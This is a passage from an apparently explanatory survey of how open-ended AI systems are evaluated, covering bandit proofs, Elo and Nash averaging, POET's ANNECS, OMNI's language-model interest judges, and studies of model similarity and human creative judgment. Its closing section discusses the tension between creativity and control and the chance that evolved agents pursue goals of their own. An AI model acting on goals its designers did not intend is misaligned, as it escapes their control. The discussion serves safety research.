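The paper then constructs an environment that does qualify, the *insatiable linear bandit*. It works like an endless row of switches. At each step, the agent turns on any finite number of them, and its reward is the sum of their values plus some noise. Switches left off add nothing. The values follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 percent of the switches have positive values. If the agent knows a switch's value and turns it on only when that value is positive, it gains about 0.083 per step on average. Knowing the values of 120 switches therefore adds about 10 points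 per step, and there are always more switches to learn about.

Standard methods fail in this environment. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each switch and acts as if it were true, would turn on infinitely many switches, most of them harmful. An agent limited to the first M switches can never use more than M bits. The paper proves that an agent can succeed if it starts with a few switches and adds more on a suitable schedule.

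The rewards can also be bounded. In a variant, the agent receives either 0 or 1, and a higher sum makes a 1 more likely. This environment is still open-ended, because getting closer to a perfect score takes ever more information.

The proofs apply only to bandits, where an action does not change the situation the agent faces next. The paper names environments with changing states as the next step, and acknowledges that somebody has to supply the schedule the successful agent depends on. Calculating the bit-equivalent also requires a probability for every possible θ, which nobody has for a system like Picbreeder or a self-modifying coding agent.

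A more basic limitation for evaluating open-ended systems in general is that the definition starts from a given reward function, which is a fixed objective. The bit-equivalent can show that an agent needs ever more knowledge to improve on this objective, but it does not count discoveries that the reward does not cover. The successful agent keeps getting better at choosing switches and never does anything else. A system can therefore satisfy this definition without producing much that people would call new, just as a random walk can satisfy the other definition without improving.

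### Running the test with people or models

Hughes and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their definition. People could give feedback on how novel and learnable the artifacts are, language models could act as judges, or a statistical model could learn from the artifacts as they arrive. They also note that an experiment could measure how well people predict a system's output.

If the observer is a model, a researcher could save a copy of it after each artifact and have every copy predict all the later artifacts. One hundred artifacts would give 4,950 losses, and estimating the average losses would require running the system repeatedly. People cannot unlearn what they have seen, so an experiment with people would need separate groups, each shown a history of a different length. The groups would then predict the same later artifacts, perhaps by picking the real one from several candidates.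 Even a complete table of these losses would cover only the artifacts produced so far.

Hughes and colleagues support their own examples, such as the Go program AlphaGo, by arguing from published results. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) also describe their system as open-ended by this definition. The system trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates by repeatedly generating competent teammates that the agent still works badly with. The teammates are the artifacts and the agent is the observer. The experiments show that the trained agent cooperates better with teammates it has never met, but this is different from being able to predict later teammates. The observer also helps produce the artifacts, because its weaknesses determine which teammates the system generates next.

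An earlier experiment by Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, did measure a model's predictions at two different times. They studied grids of cells similar to the Game of Life, but with three possible states per cell. A small neural network learned to predict each cell from its neighbors at time T, and the researchers then tested it on the same grid τ steps later. The score was:

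score = loss at time T / loss at time T + τ

They compared the scores with human judgments of 500 randomly generated rules, 46 of which had been labeled interesting because they produced visible, nontrivial structures. With the best settings, the ten highest-scoring rules were all among the 46, and the top 100 included 41 of them. Used as a classifier, the score correctly classified 95.3 percent of the rules set aside for testing. Calling every rule uninteresting was correct for about 90 percent, and a measure based on compressed file size was correct for about 91.3 percent.

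This is good evidence that a model's prediction errors can reflect what people find interesting. But the researchers chose this formula because it performed best on their labeled rules, which may have inflated the results. The score also covers only part of Hughes and colleagues' definition. The network learns from a single moment, so the experiment cannot show whether a longer history would improve its predictions. A high score means the network's old predictions still work fairly well later, a sign of lasting structure. Novelty requires later artifacts to become harder to predict, which would lower the score.

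## Measuring progress when tasks and opponents keep changing

The success rate of a system's agents shows whether the system is improving only while the tasks and opponents stay the same. Many open-ended systems invent new tasks as they run, or make their agents compete with rivals that are also learning. Suppose a walking robot finishes 60 percent of its obstacle courses in both the first and tenth weeks of a run. It may have learned nothing, or it may have improved as fast as the courses got harder. A rising score is also ambiguous, because the courses may have become easier.

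Biologists face the same difficulty. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) cites Richard Dawkins and John Krebs's argument that predators need not catch more prey as they evolve, because the prey are evolving too. Unlike biologists, who cannot race a modern predator against extinct prey, programmers can store old agents and test new ones against them.

### Ratings that change when skill does not

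In rock-paper-scissors, a program's average result depends on who else is playing. Suppose each program always plays the same move and plays every other program once, with a tie counting as half a win. In a group with equal numbers of each move, every program averages 0.5. In a group of eight rocks, one paper and one scissors, paper averages about 0.89, scissors averages about 0.11, and each rock still averages 0.5.

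| Program | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rock | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Paper | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 (8/9) |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.11 (1/9) |

No program has become more or less skillful. If four of the rocks switched to scissors, paper's average would drop to 4/9, even though paper would be playing as before.

A game like this is *cyclic*: every player's wins against some opponents come with losses against others. In a *transitive* game, players who beat stronger opponents also beat weaker ones, so a single rating can rank everybody. Elo ratings, which come from chess, assume a transitive game. They predict the chance that player i beats player j from the difference between the ratings, r:

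chance that i wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Elo predicts that a player rated 200 points above an opponent will win about 76 percent of the time. But in a group with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, all three strategies get the same rating, so Elo predicts that paper has a 50 percent chance of beating rock, when in fact it always wins.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) use three Go programs as an example: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. They also tried an extended rating that gives each player two extra numbers to capture cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

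| Match | Actual wins for the first program | Elo's prediction | Extended rating's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value against policy | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Each of the three programs usually beats one of the other two and loses to the other. Elo ratings make the wrong program the favorite in two of the three matchups.

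A player's Elo rating can also rise when someone adds more copies of an opponent it beats. This happens only when results depart from Elo's formula, because otherwise every opponent would imply the same rating for the player. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) reports cycles in real games such as StarCraft II, but finds that transitivity still seems to hold for many players. Elo therefore remains useful, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes its wide use, including to rank language models on Chatbot Arena.

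Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* to remove the effect of copies. The method finds a weighted mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, it uses the most even one. An agent's score is its average result against that mix. In the group of ten, rock, paper and scissors each receive a third of the weight, so each of the eight rocks gets 1/24. Every agent scores 0.5, and adding a ninth rock would not change the scores.

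The same method can weight tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied with the best programs. They suggest that programs had appeared better because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the equilibrium can ignore some tasks. The weights also depend on which agents and tasks are in the data, and a small change in the results can shift them abruptly. An open-ended system keeps adding agents and tasks, so Nash averages from its first and tenth weeks are not directly comparable.

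### Matches against stored ancestors

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a more direct comparison in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. They saved the best agent of each generation from both populations. After the run, the best pursuer of generation 5, for example, played the best evaders of generations 0 through 5. The results form a grid, with darker squares for bigger wins. The shading changes smoothly across the grid if the pursuers improve steadily, but forms diagonal bands if they keep returning to earlier strategies.

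Suppose the champions of six generations of a population play rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper and scissors. Each beats the one before it, which looks like unbroken progress, but the sixth, scissors, beats only the second and fifth, ties with the third, and loses to the first and fourth.

Real grids are rarely so easy to read. Of 22 published grids that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and blocks. None showed regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving two populations of rock-paper-scissors players. With a simple genetic code, the players went through a full cycle about every 40 generations and produced clear bands. Irregular cycles produced tartan, but random drift could too, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from the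 grid alone.

Steady wins over ancestors can also be a misleading measure of progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current opponents, past opponents and opponents the agents have never met. They write that experiments of this kind had not shown long-term progress against new opponents, and that agents usually abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

*Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, describes an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that separates progress against an agent's own ancestors from progress against agents from other runs. In some runs, predators and prey evolved against stored champions as well as the current one, while in others they faced only recent opponents. Agents from the runs with stored champions were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to agents from the other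 runs. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend matches between separate runs. In their own experiment, creatures fought over a cube. Matching every champion with every other over 500 generations would have taken too long, so they used champions from about one generation in ten, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100.

### Comparing whole populations

A cyclic game may have no best player, but one set of players can still be better than another. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define the *relative population performance* of population P against population Q as:

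v(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ × Aᵢⱼ × qⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the result when agent i from P meets agent j from Q, for example 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The weights p and q give the mix of agents each side would choose if both chose optimally.

Suppose P contains rock, paper and scissors, while Q contains only rock and paper. P's best mix is two-thirds paper and one-third scissors. Against rock, this scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Against paper, it ties two-thirds of the time and wins the rest, which also scores 1/3. P is therefore ahead by 1/3. Adding a hundred more copies of rock to either side would not change this.

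Researchers could apply this to a run by comparing its archive at week ten with its archive at week one. Going from rock and paper to all three moves would count as progress, but repeating the cycle would not. Adding agents to a population can never make it worse by this measure, because the best mix need not include them.

The measure stops rising once a population contains an unbeatable mix, even if its agents keep getting better at exploiting weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also measure *effective diversity*, which adds up how strongly the agents in the best mix beat one another. It replaces every negative result with zero:

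d(P) = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × max(Aᵢⱼ, 0)

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins, each weighted 1/9, so d is 1/3. If each win earned 0.25, d would be 1/12. If one agent beats all the others, d is zero, no matter how varied the others are.

Balduzzi and colleagues used this quantity as a training target in two games about dividing limited resources, and the resulting populations beat those from three other methods. However, *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) found that in two simple poker games the method performed poorly and sometimes prevented diversity. Those games give the two players different roles, which the method was not designed for.

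Neither formula can account for strategies that nobody has found yet. In a population of rocks and papers, paper looks like the best possible player until scissors appears. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a seemingly inferior agent could always turn out to be part of a larger cycle.

### POET and the count of solved challenges

When agents face obstacle courses instead of one another, researchers need a different measure. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, breeds courses together with two-legged simulated walkers that learn to cross them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, describe the process:

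1. The program makes altered copies of courses whose walkers already do well enough.
2. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers and adds the most novel of the rest.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. At intervals, it tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The original version described a course by features such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps. The enhanced version measures a course's novelty by how the walkers rank on it. Suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on flat ground. The program scales the ranks to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If tall stumps on a second course reverse the order, the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. If the walkers finish A, B, C on a third course, its distance from the flat one is zero,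 whatever it looks like.

Wang and colleagues also introduced a way to measure a run's progress, the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. The rule for counting a course is:

1. When the program creates the course, compare it with the abilities of all the walkers from the run so far, including archived ones.
2. Reject it if it is too easy or too hard for them.
3. Add one to the count if the system eventually solves it.

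The table applies the rule to four courses with invented scores. Here a course is too hard if the best earlier walker scores below 50, too easy if that walker scores above 200, and solved at a score of 230.

| Course | Best earlier walker | Best later walker | Added to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope | 240 | 260 | 0 |
| Vertical cliff | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Low stumps | 120 | 250 | 1 |
| Wide gaps | 80 | 170 | 0 |

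The gentle slope doesn't count because an earlier walker could already cross it, and the cliff doesn't count because it is too hard to cross. The wide gaps will count if a walker later crosses them.

Wang and colleagues ran both versions of POET five times, and each run of 60,000 rounds took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original version's count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version's rose almost in a straight line throughout, slowing slightly after 30,000.

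Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its courses, which could contain only a few types of obstacle. The enhanced version generated its landscapes with the kind of network that produced Picbreeder's images, so they could become ever more intricate. But it also used the new novelty measure and a stricter rule for replacing walkers, and the two curves don't show how much each change contributed.

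A second experiment supports the claim that the later courses were difficult. The researchers chose 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and tried to solve them with two standard training methods, one of which POET also used to train its walkers. They also tried raising the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2 percent. With as much computing as POET had used, these methods solved early courses but failed on the late ones. This fits the argument about stepping stones, because POET's walkers had reached the late courses through other courses that nobody had chosen as preparation.

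ANNECS is harder to interpret than this experiment because its growth can slow for different reasons. Wang and colleagues say it slowed because harder courses took longer to learn, not because new courses were running out, but the count alone would look the same in both cases. It also cannot fall, so it would not show if walkers lost skills. Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually even for the enhanced version, once that version has found everything its walkers can physically cross.

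### Comparing agents across XLand

DeepMind's XLand contains far more kinds of task than POET's obstacle courses. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a simulated 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Worlds measuring just nine by nine tiles have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and the possible goals allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The games include hide and seek and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players pick up colored spheres.

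A player earns a point for every moment its goal is met, for up to 900 moments. Totals can't be compared between tasks. If the goal is to stand near a purple sphere, a player that starts beside it can earn almost 900 points by standing still, while one that has to search for it may earn 200 at best.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divide each result by a reference score for the task and compare agents by percentiles of these normalized scores. For instance, if the reference scores are 900 for the easy task and 200 for the search, an agent that earns 450 points on the first and 180 on the second gets normalized scores of 0.5 and 0.9.

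The percentiles show weaknesses that an average hides. If one agent scores 0.5 on all ten tasks and another scores 1.0 on six and zero on four, the second has a higher average (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower 20th percentile (zero against 0.5).

Each new generation of agents redefined the normalized percentiles as performance improved. This keeps the target difficult, but it can change an old agent's score. If a later agent raises the reference for the search task from 200 to 300, the earlier result of 180 falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Comparing generations therefore requires rescoring all of them against the same references.

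The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including types of game absent from its training. This is a low standard, since an agent can meet it by achieving its goal for one moment out of 900, but the result still shows that the agent could cope with tasks it had not practiced.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied similar scoring to a later agent, AdA, which gets several attempts at each new task. The score uses only the last attempt, so an agent that learns from its earlier attempts should score higher when it gets more attempts. The paper usually reports the 20th percentile, where a value of 0.5 means that the agent scored at least 0.5 on 80 percent of the test tasks.

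Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA was open-ended for about a month of training, which implies that its gains in ability eventually tailed off. A plateau in the test score could mean that the agent's network was too small to learn more, that XLand had little left for it to learn, or that the test tasks did not measure what it was still learning. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by enlarging the network, the task space and the test one at a time, much as Channon raised Geb's limits to see whether its complexity would rise again.

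### Endless mazes

A growing count of solved tasks may be weak evidence of general ability. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that keeps inventing mazes while its agent's memory keeps growing. Every maze is new, so measures of novelty stay high. The agent struggles with each maze before solving it, so ANNECS rises too. Yet the agent may never learn to do anything except solve mazes.

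POET's novelty measure offers some protection against counting repetitive courses as progress. If larger mazes always favor the agent with the most memory, the agents rank in the same order on each one, and the mazes count as near-duplicates. But POET adds the most novel courses without requiring any minimum novelty. If every candidate is a maze, POET will still add some, and ANNECS will count those that the agents solve.

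ANNECS is useful despite this objection. Solving ever larger mazes is a real improvement, and methods that could handle POET's early courses failed on its late ones. ANNECS can therefore be evidence that a system keeps producing challenges it can learn to meet, but the total does not measure how broad the system's abilities are.

Jiang and colleagues define breadth by comparing two agents on a set of tasks. Agent A is more general than agent B if it passes more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B passes. Unlike ANNECS, this comparison detects forgetting, because an agent that learns five new tasks but gets worse at an old one does not count as more general than it was before.

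The result depends on who chooses the tasks. If the system can add its own mazes to the set, an agent that solves one more maze and forgets nothing counts as "more general", and the original problem returns. Jiang and colleagues instead mean tasks that people do or would benefit from. They want generated tasks to stay close to these, since even an excellent Minecraft player could not be trusted to drive a car. They say that finding a general measure of open-ended learning is still an unsolved problem, and suggest that such a measure might combine the novelty of tasks with how agents behave in them. Other researchers filter out uninteresting tasks before counting the rest.

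More recent work often avoids the problem by testing agents on tasks from outside the system. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, which trains agents for laser tag and car racing by choosing combinations of level and opponent on which they can still improve a lot. During training, the laser-tag levels gain more walls and the racetracks gain more sharp turns. The evaluation matches agents from different training methods against each other and tests them on separate levels designed by people, including Formula 1 tracks. It also matches these agents against specialists trained on the human-designed levels.

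This is better evidence of skill than a count of generated levels, because MAESTRO did not choose the test tracks. But the average result against other agents still depends on which agents take part, just as paper's average result in rock-paper-scissors depends on how many opponents play rock. The human-designed levels are also a fixed benchmark, and they test only racing and laser tag. An agent that drives well on an unfamiliar Formula 1 track has learned more than its training tracks, but it may be unable to do anything except race.

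## Asking people and models what is interesting

A person would probably find a system's thousandth maze boring, even if the maze is new and the agent can learn to solve it. Formulas for novelty tend to miss this because they count any difference in the features they measure, and there is nearly always some small difference to count. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a program that rewards learning progress, the rate at which an agent improves, could keep rewarding the agent for rearranging silverware forever.

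Creativity tests can fail in a similar way. In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers list words that are as unrelated as possible and are scored on how far apart the meanings are. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle) reports that two baselines with no creative ability outscored leading language models on this task, because the score doesn't measure whether an answer is appropriate.

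Zhang and colleagues propose instead asking a language model which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or dull, and language models learn from that writing. A model might therefore recognize a dull task without anyone defining dullness.

### Filtering tasks with a language model

OMNI chooses practice tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error:

1. The program regularly tests the agent on each task and keeps two running averages of its success rate, one of which responds more slowly to new results.
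2. It measures learning progress as the gap between the two averages, after an adjustment that magnifies changes at low success rates. A gap in either direction counts, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
3. A language model reads a description of the environment and a list of what the agent already does well. It then labels other tasks as interesting or boring.
4. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and picks tasks in proportion to their weights.

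Suppose "collect seven pieces of wood" has a learning progress of 0.30 and "make a stone pickaxe" has 0.10. If the agent chose between them in proportion to learning progress alone, it would practice collecting wood 75 percent of the time. If the model labels collecting wood boring, that task's weight falls to 0.0003, and the agent practices making the pickaxe 99.7 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. For Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they chose 15 interesting tasks. They then added 90 boring variants, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. BabyAI has 1,364 tasks, such as fetching objects and opening doors in a given order. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as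 learned when the agent's success rate reached 20 percent in the first two worlds or 60 percent in the kitchen.

| World | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, probably because harder tasks such as making a pickaxe require collecting wood along the way. The kitchen result is weaker evidence that favoring interesting tasks helps. GPT-4 proposed OMNI's tasks there, while the version with learning progress alone chose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. Much of OMNI's lead may therefore come from GPT-4 proposing feasible tasks.

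In Crafter and BabyAI, replacing the language model with an oracle representing perfect judgment made almost no difference. But the researchers had themselves defined the boring tasks in Crafter as repetitions and, in further tests, combinations and synonyms of other tasks. The experiments therefore show that a model can recognize obviously redundant tasks. They did not test whether it can recognize a strange task that will later prove useful, which is much harder.

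### Writing new tasks as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets the system write its own tasks. The system picks a task from its archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, including some that the agent failed. A language model takes these as input and describes a new task meant to be interesting and learnable. It then writes the task as Python code for a physics simulator, including the objects, the reward and a test for success.

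Because the model has seen only part of the archive, a language model does a second check, comparing the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejecting it if it is not interestingly different. A simulated robot trains on each remaining task, starting from the skills of the robot that solved the closest earlier task. In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and then a bridge with both. The robots in that run solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only one task.

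Faldor and colleagues measured progress by extending ANNECS, which counts the new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when created and that the system later solved. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, counts only those tasks that a language model also judges interesting compared with the ones already solved. Over five runs, the count kept rising. The full system scored significantly higher than a version without an archive and one that neither prompted for interesting tasks nor checked for them.

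The second comparison is partly circular. In the full system, language models were told to propose interesting tasks and then filtered the proposals, and a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting. The other version could score lower simply because its tasks had not been selected to suit such a judge. Faldor and colleagues also placed embeddings of the tasks on a grid, and the full system filled more cells. This evidence is more independent, but it concerns variety rather than interestingness, and those runs skipped training and assumed the robot could solve every task.

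Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people to check the system's verdicts on whether the robot had completed a task. The people agreed with 72.7 percent of the verdicts, which did not cover whether the tasks were interesting. The disagreements still matter for ANNECS-OMNI, which counts only completed tasks.

### How alike language models are

If language models tend to produce the same ideas, one model's judgment of another's work may not be independent. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, then measured the answers' similarity by comparing their embeddings. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models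 wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers score when they express different ideas. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) builds a stricter baseline from answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2 percent of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

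Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and a thief came second with 4.5 percent. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reflecting human habits. Testing this would require human answers to the same request, but when the researchers tried to collect some online, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

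Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models in *NoveltyBench* and found much less variety in their answers than among human writers. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the benchmark groups a model's equivalent answers and counts the groups. If eight of ten answers compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a candle, the count is 3.

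Rewording a request can help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or the answer most models would give. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### Model judges where people disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They then compared the average human judgments with scores from ordinary language models, reward models (which developers train to predict human preferences) and language models prompted to act as judges.

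The models' scores matched the human averages less well when people disagreed about an answer, and when several answers were about equally good. Reward models often gave clearly different scores to answers that people liked equally. A system trained on those scores would learn to favor some answers over others for no good reason.

Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge, because small errors can change the order of answers that are nearly equal in quality, and the average rating is a less precise target when people disagree. It would be useful to measure how well one person's ratings match the average of the other 24 on the same answers. If that agreement falls just as much, the models are no worse than a typical person at judging these cases.

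### Research ideas before and after the work

Even if a model matched human judgments perfectly, those judgments could be a poor guide to which ideas will succeed. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose projects on the same set of topics about prompting language models. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

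The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it around the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The AI agent had more ideas to choose from. It generated 4,000 per topic and submitted only the highest-ranked, though only about 200 were distinct.

The reviewers hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then compared those rankings with the other half's ratings. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of complete papers for a 2021 conference reached 66 percent. The best of five AI judges matched the human reviewers 53.3 percent of the time. Those judges used models from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but disagreement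 among the reviewers makes it hard to tell what a better score would mean.

For a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's, assigned at random within the researchers' preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

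| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI's ideas ended up slightly behind, but none of the final differences was statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per idea. The study is therefore stronger evidence that first impressions of the AI's ideas were too favorable than that the human ideas were better.

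The reviews suggest that this happened because reviewers often assumed before the work that a method would succeed, and afterward could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. To save time and money, the researchers also used automatic scoring instead of a planned study with human participants for six of the AI's ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

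The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because a disappointing result does not make a method less new. Reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work once they saw the details, or their first ratings may partly have reflected how promising an idea sounded. Either way, a model that learned to predict the first ratings would have learned to reward ideas that sound good in a proposal. But the second ratings came soon after the work ended, so they could not show whether a project with poor results would later prove to be a stepping stone.

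### How far professionals agree

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement about creative work often reflects differences in taste rather than error. They asked 28 professionals to judge AI-made advertisements, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. The professionals compared outputs in pairs, explained their choices, and rated each output for visual appeal, usability and how well it followed the instructions. They made about 15,000 judgments across three stages of work: exploring ideas, developing one and making final corrections.

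Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all evaluators rank the outputs in the same order. They report these values for two kinds of work:

| Stage | Advertising images | Landing pages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | 0.345 | 0.484 |
| Developing one | 0.436 | 0.293 |
| Final corrections | 0.549 | 0.333 |

W can look higher than the agreement really is. The study planned for five evaluators per kind of work, and five random rankings would give a W of about 0.2 on average. For m evaluators, the average correlation between two people's rankings is:

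average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With five evaluators, the values in the table correspond to correlations from 0.12 to 0.44, so even the professionals who agreed most were far from unanimous.

The evaluators came to agree more about advertisements as they focused on things people can check, such as whether text was readable. With landing pages, every model's final versions worked well enough, and the evaluators increasingly chose by personal preference. They also agreed more about whether an output followed its instructions than about its visual appeal. An open-ended system often has no instructions to follow, so its evaluators would have to rely more on the kind of judgment these professionals disagreed about.

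In four of the five kinds of work, different models had the highest published win rates at different stages, so one overall ranking would hide useful information. But with so few evaluators, a few people with unusual tastes could change the results. Most of the researchers work for Contra, the network that supplied the professionals.

### Whose taste should count

One reason to treat human taste as the standard is that people will have to use or live with what an open-ended system makes. A practical reason is that something has to distinguish new skills from trivial variations, such as another arrangement of silverware. OMNI's agents learned more when a model trained on human writing made that judgment.

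The main objection is that such a model learned its standards from past writing. Unless somebody retrains it, those standards stay the same however far the system moves from anything people have written about. Faldor and colleagues answer that their judge is also given the growing archive, which they hypothesize could help it judge discoveries unlike its training data. The archive makes the judge more flexible than a fixed objective, because a task can be interesting early in a run and boring later. But it cannot give the judge new standards for what is worth doing. In 2005, for example, a judge trained on papers about machine translation might well have rated neural networks a dead end.

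Zhang and colleagues, who developed OMNI, also expect any model of what people find interesting to show flaws once a system optimizes for its scores. They suggest retraining the model on new human ratings as often as necessary. This would keep it up to date with people's tastes, but it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the high ratings for research ideas that later disappointed.

Averaging the ratings can also favor dull pictures over ones that divide people. Suppose two of five people give a strange picture 5 out of 5 and the others give it 1. Its average is 2.6, lower than that of a dull picture that everybody rates 3. Picbreeder avoided this problem because one visitor's interest was enough to keep a line of images going. Hopkins and colleagues similarly conclude that AI developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't.

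However, keeping everything that somebody likes can mean keeping meaningless work, such as the gray patterns in Earle and colleagues' rerun of Picbreeder. People can also disagree because they are bored or careless, rather than because their tastes differ. Asking the same evaluators to rate the same work again a month later would help distinguish these causes, since a real difference in taste should persist and a careless rating probably would not.

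## Testing systems whose behaviour cannot be listed in advance

Developers usually test an AI system for dangers they have already thought of, but an open-ended system may do something they did not foresee. Unlike a strange picture on Picbreeder, a strange action by a robot, or by an agent with access to somebody's email, could do harm. Hughes and colleagues warn that the danger grows when an open-ended system can act on its environment immediately.

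### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. It compares two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share every finding, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which probably slows progress. Restricting an open-ended search may likewise prevent useful discoveries along with harmful ones.

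Open-ended search is difficult to control partly because designers influence the results only indirectly. Designers who want a program to sort photographs accurately can reward accuracy, but those who want an open-ended search to produce intelligent agents may reward only survival and reproduction and hope that intelligence follows. The agents may then pursue goals of their own. Hunger, for example, helped our ancestors survive but now leads many people to overeat.

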